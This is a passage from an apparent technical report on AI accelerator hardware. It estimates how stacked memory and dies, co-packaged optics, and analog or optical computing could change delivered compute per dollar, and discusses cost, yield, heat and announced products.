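Other kinds of memory could take over part of HBM's work. Groq and Cerebras tried to keep whole models in on-chip SRAM, but both later had to add external DRAM. SanDisk has proposed High Bandwidth Flash, which stacks flash memory as HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one such stack could hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack of the same bandwidth, but would use up to twice the power. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to start a read, so it would suit storing weights during inference but not KV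 caches or training.

### Ways of joining dies

Accelerators today use 2.5D packaging, in which logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them through tiny solder balls called microbumps. TSMC calls its version CoWoS and measures package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 860 square millimetres. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. For 2029, it plans a larger CoWoS and a 40-reticle package called SoW-X.

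Larger packages do not solve the memory problem. Rubin has four HBM stacks per compute die, while TSMC's 14-reticle example has two, so each stack would need twice the bandwidth to keep bandwidth per compute die constant. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that shortages of interposer and stacking capacity have also repeatedly held back accelerator production.

Stacking memory on logic lets data cross the whole face of a die, whereas in a side-by-side layout data can leave only along the edges. Ma and Patterson distinguish two versions. Designers can place compute circuits in the base die of an ordinary HBM stack, which keeps the bandwidth the same but uses two to three times less power because the data travels less far. Or they can design a new, denser connection between memory and logic, which also raises bandwidth.

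Manufacturers can also stack logic dies on each other. Hybrid bonding joins two dies copper to copper, without solder. TSMC's planned A14-on-A14 stacks will have 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as its N2-on-N2 stacks.

imec's CMOS 2.0 goes further by dividing a single chip into layers for logic, memory and power. Each layer would use the process that suits it, and a factory would bond whole wafers together to make the equivalent of one die. The approach also relies on backside power and the stacked transistors on imec's roadmap. Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* explains that the wafers must line up to within 100 nanometres and that factories have to grind some of them down to about 20 micrometres.

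| Method | Spacing of connections, micrometres | Connections per square millimetre | Energy per bit, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbumps | 40–50 | 400–625 | 3–5.5 for a complete HBM read |
| Hybrid bonding | 1–3 | about 110,000 at a spacing of 3 | 0.3–0.88 for the connection alone |
| CMOS 2.0 | under 2 | over 250,000 | |

The hybrid-bonding figures come from *M3D-FLOW* (2026), a proposal for putting DRAM directly on logic. The HBM range combines Google's 7 nm figures with Ma and Patterson's estimate of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack. The HBM and hybrid-bonding energy figures are not fully comparable, because an HBM read includes the energy used inside the DRAM. Ma and Patterson's twofold to threefold saving is a better guide to what moving logic closer to the memory can achieve.

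### What stacking does to cost per FLOP

Two stacked dies use almost as much silicon as two separate ones. In *TensorPool* (2026), a processor designed for mobile networks, splitting the chip into two bonded layers shrank its footprint 2.32x, more than the expected twofold, because the layers needed less space for wiring. Together, the two layers use 14% less silicon than the single-layer version. For a B200, a 14% saving on logic dies would be worth about $130, or less than 1% of the all-in cost even after adding Nvidia's usual margin.

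The larger savings come from the rest of the system. The table applies the cost-share rule to the Blackwell breakdown, under assumptions that favour stacking.

| Source of the gain | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer servers and network links per FLOP | This 19% of the all-in cost halves | 1.10x |
| Less power and cooling equipment | Memory traffic takes a third of the power and falls by a factor of 2–3 | 1.06–1.08x |
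| Less waiting for memory in training | Half to all of a 29% delay disappears | 1.17–1.41x |
| All three together | | 1.4–1.7x |

Spread over ten years, the total gain is 1.03x to 1.05x a year. Most of it comes from keeping the arithmetic circuits busy, which spreads the cost of the whole system over more useful work. The network saving is probably too high, because a package with twice the computation has more data to exchange with other packages. The power saving overlaps with the 1.05x to 1.07x a year from better chip design, so a forecast should not count both in full.

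Bonding also makes each chip more expensive to manufacture. An extra $1,000 per chip would raise the all-in cost by 1.2%, or by about 6% if Nvidia raised its price to keep its gross margin of around 80%. The 6% increase would cancel most of the saving on power equipment.

Decoding benefits much more from stacking because its speed rises almost in proportion to bandwidth. If stacked memory doubled a chip's bandwidth and raised its price by half, the all-in cost would rise by about 20%, since accelerators make up 39% of that cost. The system would produce 1.7 times as many tokens per dollar, but its peak FLOP/s per dollar would fall by a sixth, so a forecast based on peak speed would show a decline in price-performance.

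Stacking can also save money by moving circuits to an older process. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026), a design for an inference chip, moves 51 square millimetres of interface circuits from a 7 nm die to a 45 nm one, where the silicon costs 4.7 times less. At the paper's wafer prices, that saves about $5 per chip before yield losses, so the design is cheaper than its two-die alternative only if the extra bonding step costs less than that. The saving would be larger for SRAM moved off N2, where each wafer costs around $30,000.

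### Yield

A stack works only if every layer and every bond works. If a factory bonds whole wafers, it can't discard bad dies first, so the layers' yields multiply. At the B200's 60% yield, 36% of two-layer stacks and 13% of four-layer stacks would work. Each B200 die costs about $260 before testing, so a working two-layer stack would cost about $1,450, compared with $870 for two dies that have passed testing.

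Testing each die before bonding removes most of this penalty. The same two good dies would cost about $970 per working stack if 90% of bonds succeeded and $880 if 99% did. For *Tri-Stack-PIM*, total cost changes by less than 4% across that range. Small losses still add up in tall stacks, so a 16-layer HBM stack with a 99% success rate per bond would survive assembly only 85% of the time.

CMOS 2.0 bonds whole wafers, so it needs small dies or very high yields. With 200 mm² dies at the 87% yield estimated earlier, a two-layer stack would yield 76% and a four-layer stack 57%. Large packages have a similar problem even without stacking, because one bad die can ruin all the others. Mark Gardener of Intel, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, gives the example of a 50-tile package in which a single faulty GPU wastes 49 good tiles. Inspectors also struggle to find gaps between layers once a stack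 is bonded.

### Heat

A chip's temperature rise above its coolant's is proportional to the heat it gives off and to the thermal resistance between them. Stacking increases both. Two working dies release twice the heat through the same surface, and heat from the die farther from the cooler must also cross the other die, its wiring and the bonding layer. If an unstacked GPU ran at 69°C with coolant at 30°C, doubling its heat output would raise its temperature to about 108°C, even without the added resistance.

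Logic stacked on logic is harder to cool than memory stacked on logic. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) explains that memory layers usually run cooler than the compute die, while stacked logic can put two hot layers directly above each other. In one study it describes, simply folding a commercial processor into layers raised thermal stress, but dividing the chip with heat in mind greatly reduced that increase.

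The most detailed study of stacking memory on logic is a set of simulations that imec presented at the IEDM conference in December 2025. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes a GPU with four HBM stacks on top, each containing twelve DRAM dies, and a cooler above the memory. Under a realistic training load, the simulated GPU peaked at 141.7°C, far too hot for either the GPU or the memory. With the HBM beside the GPU instead, the peak was 69.1°C.

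imec then tried merging the HBM stacks, improving the silicon that carries heat away, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU. Together these changes brought the peak down to 70.8°C. Halving the GPU's clock speed accounted for the drop from 120°C to below 100°C, imec's target for the memory, and slowed training by 28%.

imec concluded that the stacked package still beats the side-by-side one, but it was comparing performance per unit of package area. Performance per dollar is a harder test. If halving the clock halves the power, the power and cooling equipment for each chip also costs half as much, and the system costs 0.835 times its original price. At 72% of the speed, it delivers 0.86 times the price-performance of the same GPU at full clock. More bandwidth and fewer packages would have to make up the difference.

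Better materials could reduce the need to slow the chips. Hybrid bonding replaces solder and the filler around it with a thin layer of copper and insulator, which should conduct heat better. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) warns that the advantage may shrink as the copper pads get smaller. TensorPool's designers cite a study in which diamond carried heat out of a 15-layer stack and kept it below 125°C with up to 89 watts per square centimetre in each layer, about the same as an H100 GPU's maximum of about 86. But 125°C is well above imec's limit for HBM.

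Chips used for decoding can also have lower arithmetic throughput. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, because decoding needs few operations per byte. This approach suits inference chips much better than training chips.

### Announced products

AMD already sells accelerators with bonded dies. Other companies plan to follow with more ambitious stacks.

| Date | Company | Plan |
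|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Broadcom | First 2 nm processor with two dies bonded face to face, for Fujitsu (now shipping) |
| Second half of 2026 | Broadcom | Stacked accelerators for other customers |
| 2027 | Nvidia | Rubin Ultra, with four compute dies and 1 terabyte of HBM4E |
| 2028 | Nvidia | Feynman, with stacked dies and custom HBM |
| 2028 | TSMC | 14-reticle CoWoS |
| 2029 | TSMC | A14-on-A14 stacking and 40-reticle SoW-X |

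Broadcom designs chips for other companies (Broadcom, 2026) and expects to sell at least a million 3D stacked chips by 2027, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Broadcom expects to sell 1 million 3D stacked chips by 2027* (2026). For comparison, Epoch assumes Nvidia will make roughly five million Blackwell chips. The Nvidia dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

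Nvidia's custom memory, NVHBM, uses a base die made on TSMC's 3 nm process. HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Nvidia promises 30% more bandwidth and 15% less power than HBM4E. If both hold at once, the energy per bit would fall by about a third. Amir's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (2026) reports that Nvidia lets almost nobody else buy the memory, so other chipmakers may not benefit.

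As of April 2026, Nvidia had not disclosed which dies Feynman will stack. TSMC's schedule rules out stacking two A14 dies in 2028. Because of heat, a layer of SRAM under the logic is more likely than two layers of compute. This design would also move SRAM, which has almost stopped shrinking, off the most expensive process, and would increase Feynman's bandwidth and on-chip memory more than its peak FLOP/s.

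## Optical links between chips

Stacked dies speed up traffic inside a package, but large AI models run on thousands of packages that have to exchange data. The fastest links between packages use copper wires, which reach only a metre or two. Optical fibre reaches much farther, but converting electrical signals to light and back takes energy and expensive parts. On the estimates below, better optical links could multiply delivered FLOP per dollar by 1.05 to 1.4, as a one-time gain. The upper figure depends on how long chips now wait for the network, which operators rarely publish.

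### Why slow links leave chips idle

A Blackwell chip typically delivers 1.5 × 10^15 FP8 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 2,100 years. Finishing in three months would take about 8,500 chips. Each chip works on part of the data or part of the model and regularly needs results from the others. Running a finished model also takes several chips if its weights do not fit in one chip's memory. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights do not fit on one H100.

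Clusters carry this traffic on two main networks. The scale-up network connects a small group of chips tightly enough for them to share memory, and the scale-out network connects the groups. Nvidia's scale-up network, NVLink, connects the 72 GPUs of a Blackwell rack over copper. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives its bandwidth as 900 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction, compared with 100 for the scale-out network.

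The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Take a made-up model whose experts have 64 million weights each and sit on different chips. A token arrives as 8,000 FP16 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. The expert does 128 million operations on it and returns a result of the same size. If the load is even, each chip sends 32 kilobytes per token it processes, half of it outgoing tokens and half results for other chips. Suppose a GB300 could do 3 × 10^15 operations a second, 60% of its FP8 peak, if it never waited for the network:

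- arithmetic: 1.28 × 10^8 ÷ (3 × 10^15) = 43 nanoseconds
- sending within the rack: 32,000 ÷ (9 × 10^11) = 36 nanoseconds
- sending between racks: 32,000 ÷ 10^11 = 320 nanoseconds

If the chip alternates between calculating and communicating, its arithmetic circuits are busy 54% of the time when data stays within the rack and 12% when it travels between racks. Good software does both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. The circuits could then run continuously within the rack, but they would still be busy only 13% of the time between racks, where a faster chip would finish no sooner. Developers therefore try to keep each layer's experts inside one rack, which limits how they can divide up a model.

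### The path of a bit

Data leaves the processor on hundreds of slow connections, each running at about 4 gigabits a second. A circuit called a SerDes merges these into a few fast lanes, which now run at 200 gigabits a second. Wires weaken and distort the signal, and both effects grow with distance and data rate, so the chip uses most of the link's energy to correct for them. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, put the energy needed for merging at 0.25 picojoules per bit and for correction on a longer link at more than 4.

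Engineers measure signal loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB cuts the signal's power tenfold. At 200 gigabits a second, a signal loses 22 dB between the processor and the front panel of its box, which leaves 1/160 of its power. Glass fibre loses less than 0.3 dB per kilometre. Kohli and Teissier estimate that an unpowered copper cable reaches about one metre at 200 gigabits a second, while Patel and colleagues put the limit at two metres. A 72-GPU rack contains over 5,000 such cables, with a total length of 3.2 kilometres.

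Faster copper links are getting harder to make. NVLink's bandwidth has grown 11x since its first version, almost entirely because each lane became ten times faster. For Rubin, Nvidia doubled bandwidth again by sending data both ways over the same wires. A copper lane that carries 448 gigabits per second in one direction may not reach beyond a few centimetres.

Most optical links today use pluggable modules, which slot into the front panel. The chip's electrical signal crosses 15–30 centimetres of copper to reach the module, where a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans it up and a modulator imprints it on laser light. At the far end, a detector turns the light back into current. The DSP takes about half of the module's power, so some makers sell "linear" modules without one and leave the correction to the chip's serializer/deserializer (SerDes). Co-packaged optics puts the converter, called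 an optical engine, beside the chip. The electrical signal then travels only millimetres, so the link needs neither a module DSP nor a long-range SerDes.

| Link at 200 gigabits a second per lane | SerDes, picojoules per bit | Optics, picojoules per bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable, about 1 metre | 5 | none | 5 |
| Pluggable module with DSP | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Linear pluggable module | 5 | 5 | 10 |
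| Co-packaged optics | about 1.3 | 6.7 | 8 |

Kohli and Teissier favour VCSELs, a mature type of small laser. They expect co-packaged links built with these lasers to need about 2 picojoules per bit, but this is a projection from a laboratory result at half the lane speed.

Co-packaged optics uses less energy than pluggable modules but more than copper. A Blackwell GPU's NVLink bandwidth is 7.2 terabits per second in each direction. Replacing the copper with co-packaged links at 8 picojoules per bit would add about 43 watts per GPU, or 2% of the roughly two kilowatts that each GPU and its share of the system draw. Pluggable modules with DSPs would add 122 watts.

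TSMC claims that its COUPE optical engine, mounted inside the package, doubles power efficiency and cuts latency by 90% compared with a pluggable version on the circuit board. The best outside check on power is Meta's test of a co-packaged switch from Broadcom, which used 5.4 watts per 800 gigabits a second, compared with 15 for a pluggable module, a 2.8x improvement. Broadcom's design differs from TSMC's, so the test shows only that a gain of this size is plausible. Meta's 15 watts equals 19 picojoules per bit, nearly twice Kohli and Teissier's figure for the module. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives 21, so the table probably understates the saving.

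The claimed latency gain shrinks much more in practice. Lambda, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's co-packaged switches, measured latency 3.8% lower than with pluggable modules at rack scale and 10.1% lower at pod scale, with identical throughput. A tenfold cut in conversion delay would produce these reductions if conversion made up only 4–11% of total delay.

### Deployment in late 2026

In November 2026, Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs in Quebec with co-packaged optics (CPO) switches, which it called the first large-scale deployment. Other shipments were still small in mid-2026. TrendForce found that Nvidia was supplying selected partners and that Broadcom's shipments were limited, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. Patel and colleagues had predicted slow adoption because the savings on scale-out networks are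 modest.

Optics are expected to matter more on the scale-up network, where no product has yet replaced copper inside the rack. Patel, Xie and Nishball report in *Nvidia* (2026) that Nvidia announced two systems in March 2026 that use co-packaged optics to extend NVLink across several racks. The one due first, NVL576, joins eight racks of 72 GPUs. In *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, 大原 (2026) describes a prototype that keeps copper within each rack and adds a second layer of optical links between racks. Citing unnamed sources, he also reports that Nvidia has abandoned the original four-die Rubin Ultra because its interposer warped.

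Nvidia's next step is a co-packaged version of NVLink for Feynman in 2028. It has also built prototypes with the optical engine on the interposer, even closer to the GPU. However, TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer* describes related work on carrying eight wavelengths in one fibre as still at the research stage. The chief executive of Lightmatter, an optical engine maker, expects large volumes of co-packaged optics only from late 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *Lightmatter攜台廠OCP秀200Tbps交換器 CPO拚2029年大出貨* (2026).

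Optical circuit switches are further along. They steer light from one fibre to another, usually with tiny mirrors, without converting it to electricity. Google has used them for years to join racks of TPUs and to route around faulty ones. A circuit switch does not need replacing when data rates rise, but it cannot direct individual packets of data and takes milliseconds to change a connection. The network still needs modules at each end of the fibre, so these switches remove only part of its cost.

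### Lasers, repairs and yield

Lasers are often the first part of an optical link to fail, so most co-packaged designs keep them in separate, replaceable units away from the hot chip. Lambda's switches have 18 of these units, and ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X* reports that the switches need a quarter as many lasers as pluggable modules do. The optics also ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C.

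Meta's tests suggest that co-packaged links fail less often than pluggable ones. A co-packaged 400-gigabit port averaged 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with about 550,000 for a pluggable equivalent. Patel and colleagues calculate that an 18,000-GPU cluster needs 46,000 pluggable modules, which together carry as much data as 147,000 of those ports. At Meta's rates, one port would fail every 3.7 hours with pluggable modules and every 18 hours with co-packaged optics. The evidence comes from 15 switches that ran in a laboratory for 11 months. The improvement of about 5x is well short of the 15x that NVIDIA claims.

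A failure inside a package can do more damage than a broken pluggable module, which disables one link and takes a technician minutes to replace. An unrepairable fault in the switch Meta tested could disable 64 ports. Drew Alduino of Meta, quoted in Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026), thinks the industry has shown that it can build these systems and now has to ask whether it should, because operators must buy spare capacity to cover such faults. Co-packaged optics had nonetheless been more reliable in Meta's tests, which by then exceeded 50 million device-hours. The Open CPX MSA Group, a group of suppliers, published a specification in September 2026 for optical engines that plug into sockets beside the chip, which would make repairs easier and let buyers choose between suppliers.

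Manufacturing is the more immediate constraint. An optical engine combines lasers (or connections to them), modulators and detectors, and a fault in any one can ruin the whole engine. 许 reports in *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货* that only a few suppliers can make the engines in volume, and that the engines compete with AI chips for TSMC's advanced packaging.

### How much optics can add

The direct saving comes from cheaper scale-out networks. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged switches cut networking cost by 31% in a network with three layers of switches, or by 46% if the operator can manage with two. With L layers of k-port switches, a network can connect at most

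2 × (k/2)^L

Two layers of 144-port switches connect 10,368 GPUs, about the size of Lambda's cluster, and two layers of 512-port switches connect 131,072. Networking is 13% of the all-in cost in Bernstein's breakdown, so the cost-share rule gives a price-performance gain of 1.04x to 1.06x, and even a free network would give only 1.15x.

Buyers may not get the whole saving. The optical engines and lasers for one switch cost about $35,000–40,000, half the price of the pluggable modules they replace. If the switch maker adds a 60% gross margin, they would cost the buyer $80,000–90,000, more than generic modules. Pluggable modules are improving too, with NVIDIA and Cisco planning a version 1.3 times as power-efficient as current ones.

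The power saving is smaller because networking takes only 9% of a cluster's power. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged optics reduces total cluster power by 2–4%. TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (2026) reports a saving of 3 kilowatts per rack at Lambda, which is 2% if the rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 150 kilowatts. The saving reduces spending on power and cooling equipment, which multiplies price-performance by about 1.01.

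Co-packaged optics also help by failing less often. If each failure stopped the whole 18,000-GPU cluster for ten minutes, the cluster would lose 4.5% of its time with pluggable modules and 0.9% with co-packaged optics, a 1.04x gain in running time. Software can route around many faults, so the true gain is probably lower.

The largest possible gain would come from reducing the time chips spend waiting for the network. That requires more bandwidth, since Lambda's switches matched the throughput of pluggable modules but did not exceed it. Optical NVLink would supply that bandwidth between racks. Patel and colleagues estimate that an optical engine for 3.2 terabits a second costs about $1,000. A Blackwell GPU would need 2.25 engines, plus another 2.25 at the switch, for a total of $4,500, or $11,250 with a 60% margin. That adds 5–14% to an all-in cost of $82,000. The table assumes that chips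 spend 10–25% of their time waiting for the network and that optics removes between half and all of that wait.

| Source of the gain | Effect on delivered FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Cheaper scale-out network | 1.04–1.06x |
| Less power and cooling equipment | 1.01x |
| Fewer interruptions | up to 1.04x |
| Less waiting for data | 1.05–1.33x |
| Cost of optical links to the accelerator | 0.88–0.95x |

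The most favourable figures in every row give a total gain of 1.4x. If chips wait only 10% of the time and optics halves that, the new links cost at least as much as they save. A buyer would then keep copper inside the rack and gain about 1.05x from better switches. Spread over ten years, these totals are equivalent to 1.005x to 1.03x a year. The gain from less waiting overlaps with the higher utilization that better chip design and stacked memory might bring, because removing one delay often exposes another.

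A second cut in networking costs would help much less than the first. After the first cut, networking would be only 7–9% of the remaining cost, so another cut of the same size would improve price-performance by only 1.03x to 1.04x. Bandwidth can keep growing, but so does the need for it. Between the P100 and the GB200, NVLink became 11 times faster while TPP rose about 130-fold, so each chip now does 12 times as much work for every bit it can exchange. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that Nvidia plans to raise bandwidth per rack from 130 terabytes a second with Blackwell to over 1,000 with Feynman. If a Feynman rack holds 144 GPUs, bandwidth per GPU would grow about 1.4x a year, slower than the 1.6x a year that TPP grew from the V100 to Rubin. At those rates, optics would slow the decline in utilization without reversing it.

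## Analog, in-memory and optical computing

Several companies want to multiply matrices with light, or with electric currents inside a memory array, because this can take very little energy. The system still has to fetch the numbers, turn them into analog signals and turn the results back into bits. Arithmetic also takes only a quarter to two-fifths of an H100's energy, so the chip's FLOP per joule would rise by 1.3x to 1.7x if arithmetic used no energy at all. Published demonstrations have run models thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, and analog and optical chips will probably supply well under 1% of AI compute in the early 2030s.

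### Multiplying inside a memory array

An analog in-memory chip stores each neural network weight in a memory cell and multiplies by it there. *ROMER* (2026), which presents a method for running language models on such chips, describes the usual layout as a grid of cells called a crossbar. Each cell holds its weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through. Phase-change memory sets the conductance by heating a speck of material until part of it switches between a crystalline and a glassy state. Resistive memory sets it by growing or breaking a thin conducting path.

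Take the first row of the systolic-array example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a weight matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

1. The chip programs the four cells to conductances of 5, 6, 7 and 8 microsiemens.
2. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) on each row turns the inputs into 0.1 and 0.2 volts.
3. Current equals voltage times conductance, so the two cells in the left column pass 0.5 and 1.4 microamps, and the two in the right column pass 0.6 and 1.6.
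4. Currents that meet on a wire add up, which gives 1.9 microamps on the left and 2.2 on the right.
5. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the foot of each column turns the current into a number.

The exact answers are 19 and 22. A converter with steps of 0.25 microamps would round the currents to 2.0 and 2.25 microamps, so the chip would output 20 and 22.5. Phase-change cells also lose conductance over time. If the 7 drifted to 6.5, the left column would carry 1.8 microamps and the chip would output 17.5.

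All the cells work at once and the weights stay in place, so a 256 × 256 crossbar does 65,536 multiplications with 256 input conversions and 256 output conversions. Real chips need more cells and conversions. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually store a weight as the difference between two cells. For 8-bit arithmetic, Chen, Chen and Verma (2026), in *IMC-CLINIC*, split each number into two 4-bit halves, which makes four partial products, each with its own conversion. They prefer hardware that uses ordinary SRAM cells and adds up charge on small metal capacitors instead of adding up current. Capacitors match one another closely, so most of the error comes from the converter. Chen, Chen and Verma are all affiliated with EnCharge AI, which develops such chips.

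Digital in-memory computing also puts the arithmetic in or beside the memory, but it uses ordinary logic circuits, so the results are exact and the chip needs no converters. It saves the energy of moving weights, but multiplying them takes about as much energy as before.

### Multiplying with light

Optical designs encode a number as the strength of a light beam and multiply it by letting a controlled fraction of the light through. Three kinds of hardware do this:

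- An interferometer splits a beam, delays one half and recombines the two. The delay decides how much light leaves by each exit. A mesh of interferometers can multiply by a whole matrix once software has worked out all the delays.
- A ring resonator is a tiny loop beside a light channel that removes one wavelength. Each input gets its own wavelength, each ring dims one of them, and a detector adds up what remains.
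- Free-space optics shines each input across a row of pixels in a screen. Each pixel dims the light by its weight, and lenses gather every column onto one detector.

The speed of light has little to do with the appeal. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, points out that signals travel at about 0.4 times the speed of light in silicon light channels and about 0.43 times in the wires of a circuit board. The appeal is that light passing through a lens or an interferometer loses almost no energy, however many multiplications it performs on the way. The energy goes into getting data in and out. With N inputs, N outputs and N² weights,

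energy per multiplication = (energy per input + energy per output) / N + energy spent on each weight

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) makes the same argument for the product of two matrices. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but involves only two million input numbers and one million outputs. The multiplications could even use less energy than the Landauer limit allows for a digital chip, because interference is reversible, although the random arrival of photons also sets a minimum energy.

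Component figures in *Green Light* (2026), a design study for small optical chips, show how large N has to be. A 4-bit DAC draws 50 milliwatts for 0.07 nanoseconds per number, or 3.6 picojoules. Reading a result takes a detector, an amplifier and an ADC, which together use 6.7 picojoules per reading at a billion readings a second.

| Matrix size | Conversion energy per multiply-and-add, picojoules |
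|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.64 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.0025 |
| Digital 8-bit arithmetic at 7 nm, for comparison | 0.10 |

On this count, optical computing breaks even with digital arithmetic at a matrix size of about 100. The count favors optics because it leaves out the laser, the weights and the memory, and compares a 4-bit input with 8-bit arithmetic. McMahon puts the break-even size above 10,000 when the energy used to load data is included. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) outlines a design for a 4,096 × 4,096 multiplier at 4–5 bits, but notes that a larger matrix doesn't lower the energy per multiplication of anything done separately for each weight. Companies have so far built optical matrices between 16 and 128 wide.

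### What the converters take back

Converter power rises steeply with precision. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model it as

power = constant × 2^bits × conversions per second

so each extra bit doubles the energy. At 8 bits, the DAC above would use 57 picojoules instead of 3.6, and the break-even size would rise from about 100 to about 640.

Larger arrays also need converters with more bits. Suppose a column adds up 1,024 products, each between −1 and 1. The sum could reach 1,024, but positive and negative products mostly cancel, and Chen and colleagues' first-order model puts the typical sum at around the square root of 1,024, which is 32. A converter that covers the whole range uses only 1/32 of it for typical sums, which wastes five bits. Every fourfold increase in column length wastes one more bit, and restoring it doubles the converter's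 energy. At constant accuracy, quadrupling the column length therefore halves the converter energy per multiplication instead of quartering it. The most precise converters need about four times the energy for each added bit, so a longer column saves no converter energy per multiplication.

Developers can reduce some of this waste by clipping extreme values. Chen and colleagues tuned the clipping for a simulated accelerator with 9-bit converters and raised average accuracy by 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points over a standard search. The gain is useful, and it also indicates how much accuracy a language model can lose on this hardware when the settings are poor.

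System studies mostly agree that signal conversion uses much of the energy. Zhu and colleagues simulated three optical designs, each with 8 × 8 cores, at 8 bits, and found that conversion and modulation used more energy than both the laser and data movement. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) finds that analog-to-digital converters use most of the energy in an optical chip for image recognition. According to *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026), analog electronic chips use more energy per operation than digital ones when the whole system is counted, again because of converters.

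### Weights that change, and weights that do not fit

Analog hardware works best when weights stay fixed while many inputs pass through them. Attention in language models doesn't meet this condition, because the chip multiplies two matrices it has just computed. An interferometer mesh needs new delays for every new matrix, and according to Zhu and colleagues, a processor takes 1.5 milliseconds to calculate them for a matrix of only 12 × 12. Setting the delays then takes between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds if the mesh uses heat or phase-change material. Ring designs can change faster, but they encode numbers as light intensity, which is never negative, so they must split signed numbers into positive and negative parts and do two to four times the work.

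ROMER writes the KV cache into analog cells, so every new token requires writes, which are slow and gradually wear out the cells. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) presents a cell that takes less energy to write because less material has to change state. Shrinking older cells to save energy tends to make the stored values less reliable.

Capacity is the other problem. McMahon cites an IBM phase-change array with 65,536 cells in about 0.6 square millimetres, or 0.11 million per square millimetre. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), from a project supported by IBM and Micron, describes flash memory bonded into the computing array, which reaches 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. N2 SRAM storing 8-bit weights has the same density, but the flash array also does the multiplication. An 800 mm² die at that density would hold 3.8 billion weights, so Llama 3.1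 8B would need slightly more than two dies and Nemotron 3 Ultra about 140. Optical parts are much larger. McMahon gives a density of up to a million per square centimetre, compared with ten billion for transistors.

Neural networks also need other operations between matrix multiplications, such as setting negative values to zero. Most analog and optical chips do these digitally, so they have to convert the signal to digital and back at every layer.

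### What a free multiplication is worth

Chen and colleagues compare a capacitor-based array that does 128 trillion 8-bit operations per joule with a digital multiplier on a similar 28 nm process that does 5 trillion, a 25x gap. By the cost-share rule, applied to energy instead of money, a 25x saving on 25–40% of an H100's energy improves the whole chip's energy efficiency by 1.3x to 1.6x. Price-performance would improve by only 1.09x to 1.15x, because power and cooling equipment make up a third of the all-in cost. This assumes that the whole system's power use and the cost of that equipment fall in the same proportion as the chip's energy use, and that the analog chip costs no more than the one it replaces.

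Keeping the weights in place could save far more energy than making the arithmetic more efficient. Even when 100 users share each read, fetching an 8-bit weight from HBM takes about four times as much energy as the digital arithmetic that uses it. A chip that holds the whole model avoids these reads whether its arithmetic is analog or digital, and Groq, Cerebras and IBM's NorthPole chip have all done this digitally. Chen and colleagues concede that analog arrays are too small to hold a modern language model, so the system must keep streaming weights in and saves energy only on the arithmetic.

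### What the demonstrations measured

IBM has taken phase-change memory furthest. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* cites IBM's 64-core chip as the example of a mature crossbar. The chip holds about 4.2 million weights and also computes the activation functions. In 2023 IBM reported that it came close to software accuracy on small image and sequence models. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, it reached 9.8 trillion operations per joule in a fast, less precise mode and 2.5 trillion in its precise mode. An H100 reaches 2.8 trillion at its FP8 peak, counting the power used by its HBM, but it is made on a much newer process. Five copies of another IBM chip from 2023 together ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights at close to software accuracy, though other hardware did part of the digital work. The NeuRRAM chip of 2022, which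 has three million resistive-memory cells, classified small colour photographs with 85.7% accuracy.

IBM's NorthPole is a digital counterpart to the analog in-memory chips. It keeps all its memory, 224 megabytes, on the chip. IBM reported in 2023 that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made on a comparable 12 nm process, a larger gain than any analog chip has shown on a complete task. The on-chip memory limits the size of model one chip can hold, and Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits would need about 18 chips.

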